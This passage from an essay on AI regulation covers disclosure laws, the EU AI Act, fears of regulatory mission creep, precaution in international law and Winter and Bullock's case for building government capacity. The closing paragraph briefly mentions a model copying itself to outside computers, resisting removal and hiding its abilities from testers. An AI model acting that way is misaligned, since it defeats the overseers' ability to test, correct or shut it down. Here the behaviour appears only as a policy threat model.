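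Disclosure laws demand less of developers than a pause does. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and California's SB 53 make frontier developers publish their policies on catastrophic risk. Winter and Bullock (2026) observe in *Radical Optionality* that companies were already producing similar documents voluntarily. Illinois's SB 315 is a similar disclosure and audit measure. Publishing a safety policy doesn't prove that a model is safe, and requiring developers to publish one is at most weak precaution. It matches Sunstein's advice that modest evidence can justify making companies disclose a risk.

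The EU's AI Act is harder to classify. It bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring. Companies must show that high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medicine, meet certain standards before selling them, so the burden of proof is on the seller. The makers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce the risks, and a code of practice describes the reports they should write, some of which go to the European AI Office.

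That code invokes the precautionary principle, but Winter and Bullock explain that it uses the EU's version, which compares the costs of regulating with the costs of not regulating. Critics therefore misread the code when they cite it as proof that Europe ignores the benefits lost to regulation, though officials could still do the comparison badly.

The critique applies better to the rules for high-risk products. Courts and recalls could often deal with the harms these rules cover after they happen. The EU has postponed the rules to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review. Druzin and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't directly address human extinction. It is stricter about selling a hiring tool than about training a frontier model, roughly the opposite of what the argument from irreversible harm implies.

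### Whether modest rules grow stricter

Critics reply that a modest rule won't stay modest. MIT Technology Review's *Don’t Let Regulators Ruin AI* claims that regulators often can't resist extending their authority. Brownstone Institute's *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic* adds that even moderate AI proposals assume officials can resist mission creep, and that Covid gives little reason to trust them. The law article *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that the instinct to legislate often "outruns its justification".

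Dean Ball argues in his interview with Wiblin that early rules create path dependency, so a society may get stuck with rules that address the wrong problem. He opposed SB 1047 for this reason but supports SB 53, so he evidently doesn't expect every small rule to lead to a large one.

So far, AI rules have become weaker more often than stronger. California replaced a bill about preventing catastrophes with a law about disclosing plans. The Biden administration proposed that frontier developers report their safety tests to the government, but the proposal went no further after President Trump revoked the order behind it. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk products, and Anthropic has loosened its own policy.

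This record is short, though. Drug regulation tightened after disasters, and AI has not yet had one on the scale of thalidomide. If one happened, Congress might pass harsh rules in a hurry whether or not a disclosure law already existed. When it created the FDA's safety review in 1938, it had no earlier review to tighten. The critics' reply counts against the RAISE Act only if they can show that the Act makes a harsh law more likely. It could make one less likely, if officials who already understood frontier models were less inclined to panic.

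### Precaution as a duty under international law

Druzin and colleagues derive a state's duty to regulate AI from two parts of international law. They argue that the precautionary principle has become a general principle of that law, which would bind states even without a treaty on AI. They combine this with the human right to life, which requires governments to protect people from threats as well as refrain from killing them. They write that no existing framework deals with the risk of extinction. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention, the first binding treaty on the risks of AI, doesn't specifically address extinction.

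The claim about general law is doubtful. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's appeal body declined to decide whether precaution was a general principle of law. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw only a trend towards making precaution customary law.

The claim about the right to life has better support. The United Nations Human Rights Committee said in 2018 that states must protect people from reasonably foreseeable threats to life. But in the same document the committee also told states to deal with life-threatening diseases, so a government could cite the right to life in favour of developing AI for medicine. The United States has ratified the main treaty containing this right, while China has signed but not ratified it.

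If Druzin and colleagues are right, international law goes further than the Rio Declaration by requiring governments to act, but it still leaves them a wide choice of measures. Sanders could argue that only a ban fulfils this duty, while a progress advocate could argue that safety testing does.

### Preparing to regulate without restricting AI now

Winter and Bullock reject strong precaution, arguing that regulation may do more harm than the risk it prevents. They accept that the argument from catastrophe is sound in theory but doubt it settles much, since restricting AI carries catastrophic risks too. They prefer to start from the observation that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run.

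They still think governments should prepare. They argue that within ten years AI might change society as much as the industrial revolution did, and that nobody knows what it will be able to do. They also think some regulation will eventually be necessary, and that governments need years to learn how to do it well. So they want governments to avoid overregulating now, but to keep their options open by building the ability to act competently later.

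Most of their measures concern information and expertise. Companies would report to the government and undergo audits, and employees who disclosed serious dangers would have legal protection. Governments would test models, help companies guard them against theft, and pay enough to hire experts. Winter and Bullock estimate that the Biden administration's reporting rule would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months.

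They also want agencies to be able to update definitions, because a fixed one like SB 1047's $100 million threshold soon goes out of date. A few months after lawmakers passed that bill, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million.

Winter and Bullock would have governments spend almost without limit on such preparation. Even if a measure had a 95% chance of being wasted, they write, a 5% chance of helping would justify it. An invented example shows why. Suppose a $10 billion programme has a 5% chance of working, and that if it works, it lowers the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. Counting only people now alive, it saves on average

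0.05 × 0.001 × 8,000,000,000 = 400,000 lives

or one life for every $25,000, while American regulators commonly spend millions of dollars to prevent one death. But the calculation assumes that a failed programme only wastes money. If the programme also had a 5% chance of raising the risk by 0.1 points, its expected benefit would be zero.

Several critics could accept most of the package. ITIF's *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025) says that calls for a ban rest on speculation, but it supports incident monitoring and audits of high-risk systems. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to Miotti, goes further and says powerful systems should be monitored, tested and approved. Raus would accept less of the package, since he thinks existing laws and a few narrow rules are enough.

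The critics would mainly worry that a government with more power to regulate will use it. Winter and Bullock call this giving the government a hammer. They reply that elected politicians can supervise the agencies, and that reports and whistleblower protections are hard to abuse. They leave out broader emergency powers because a government could use those to punish its opponents.

That omission makes the plan less attractive to safety advocates. A well-informed agency might conclude that a training run was too dangerous and have no legal power to stop it. Congress could then grant that power, but Winter and Bullock stress that Congress works slowly, noting that only 27 bills became law in 2023. They use this to argue against cancelling state AI laws too early. It is also a reason to write a federal law before the danger is clear.

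One of their own suggestions, the if-then rule, could fill part of the gap. Congress could now pass a law that would take effect only if, for example, independent tests showed that a model could copy itself to outside computers and resist removal. Companies whose models passed the tests would lose almost nothing, which addresses much of the complaint about forgone benefits, and regulators wouldn't need a new law in an emergency. Critics and safety advocates would still disagree about where to set the trigger. Yudkowsky and Soares would reject the rule altogether, because they expect that a system dangerous enough to trigger it could hide its abilities from the testers.
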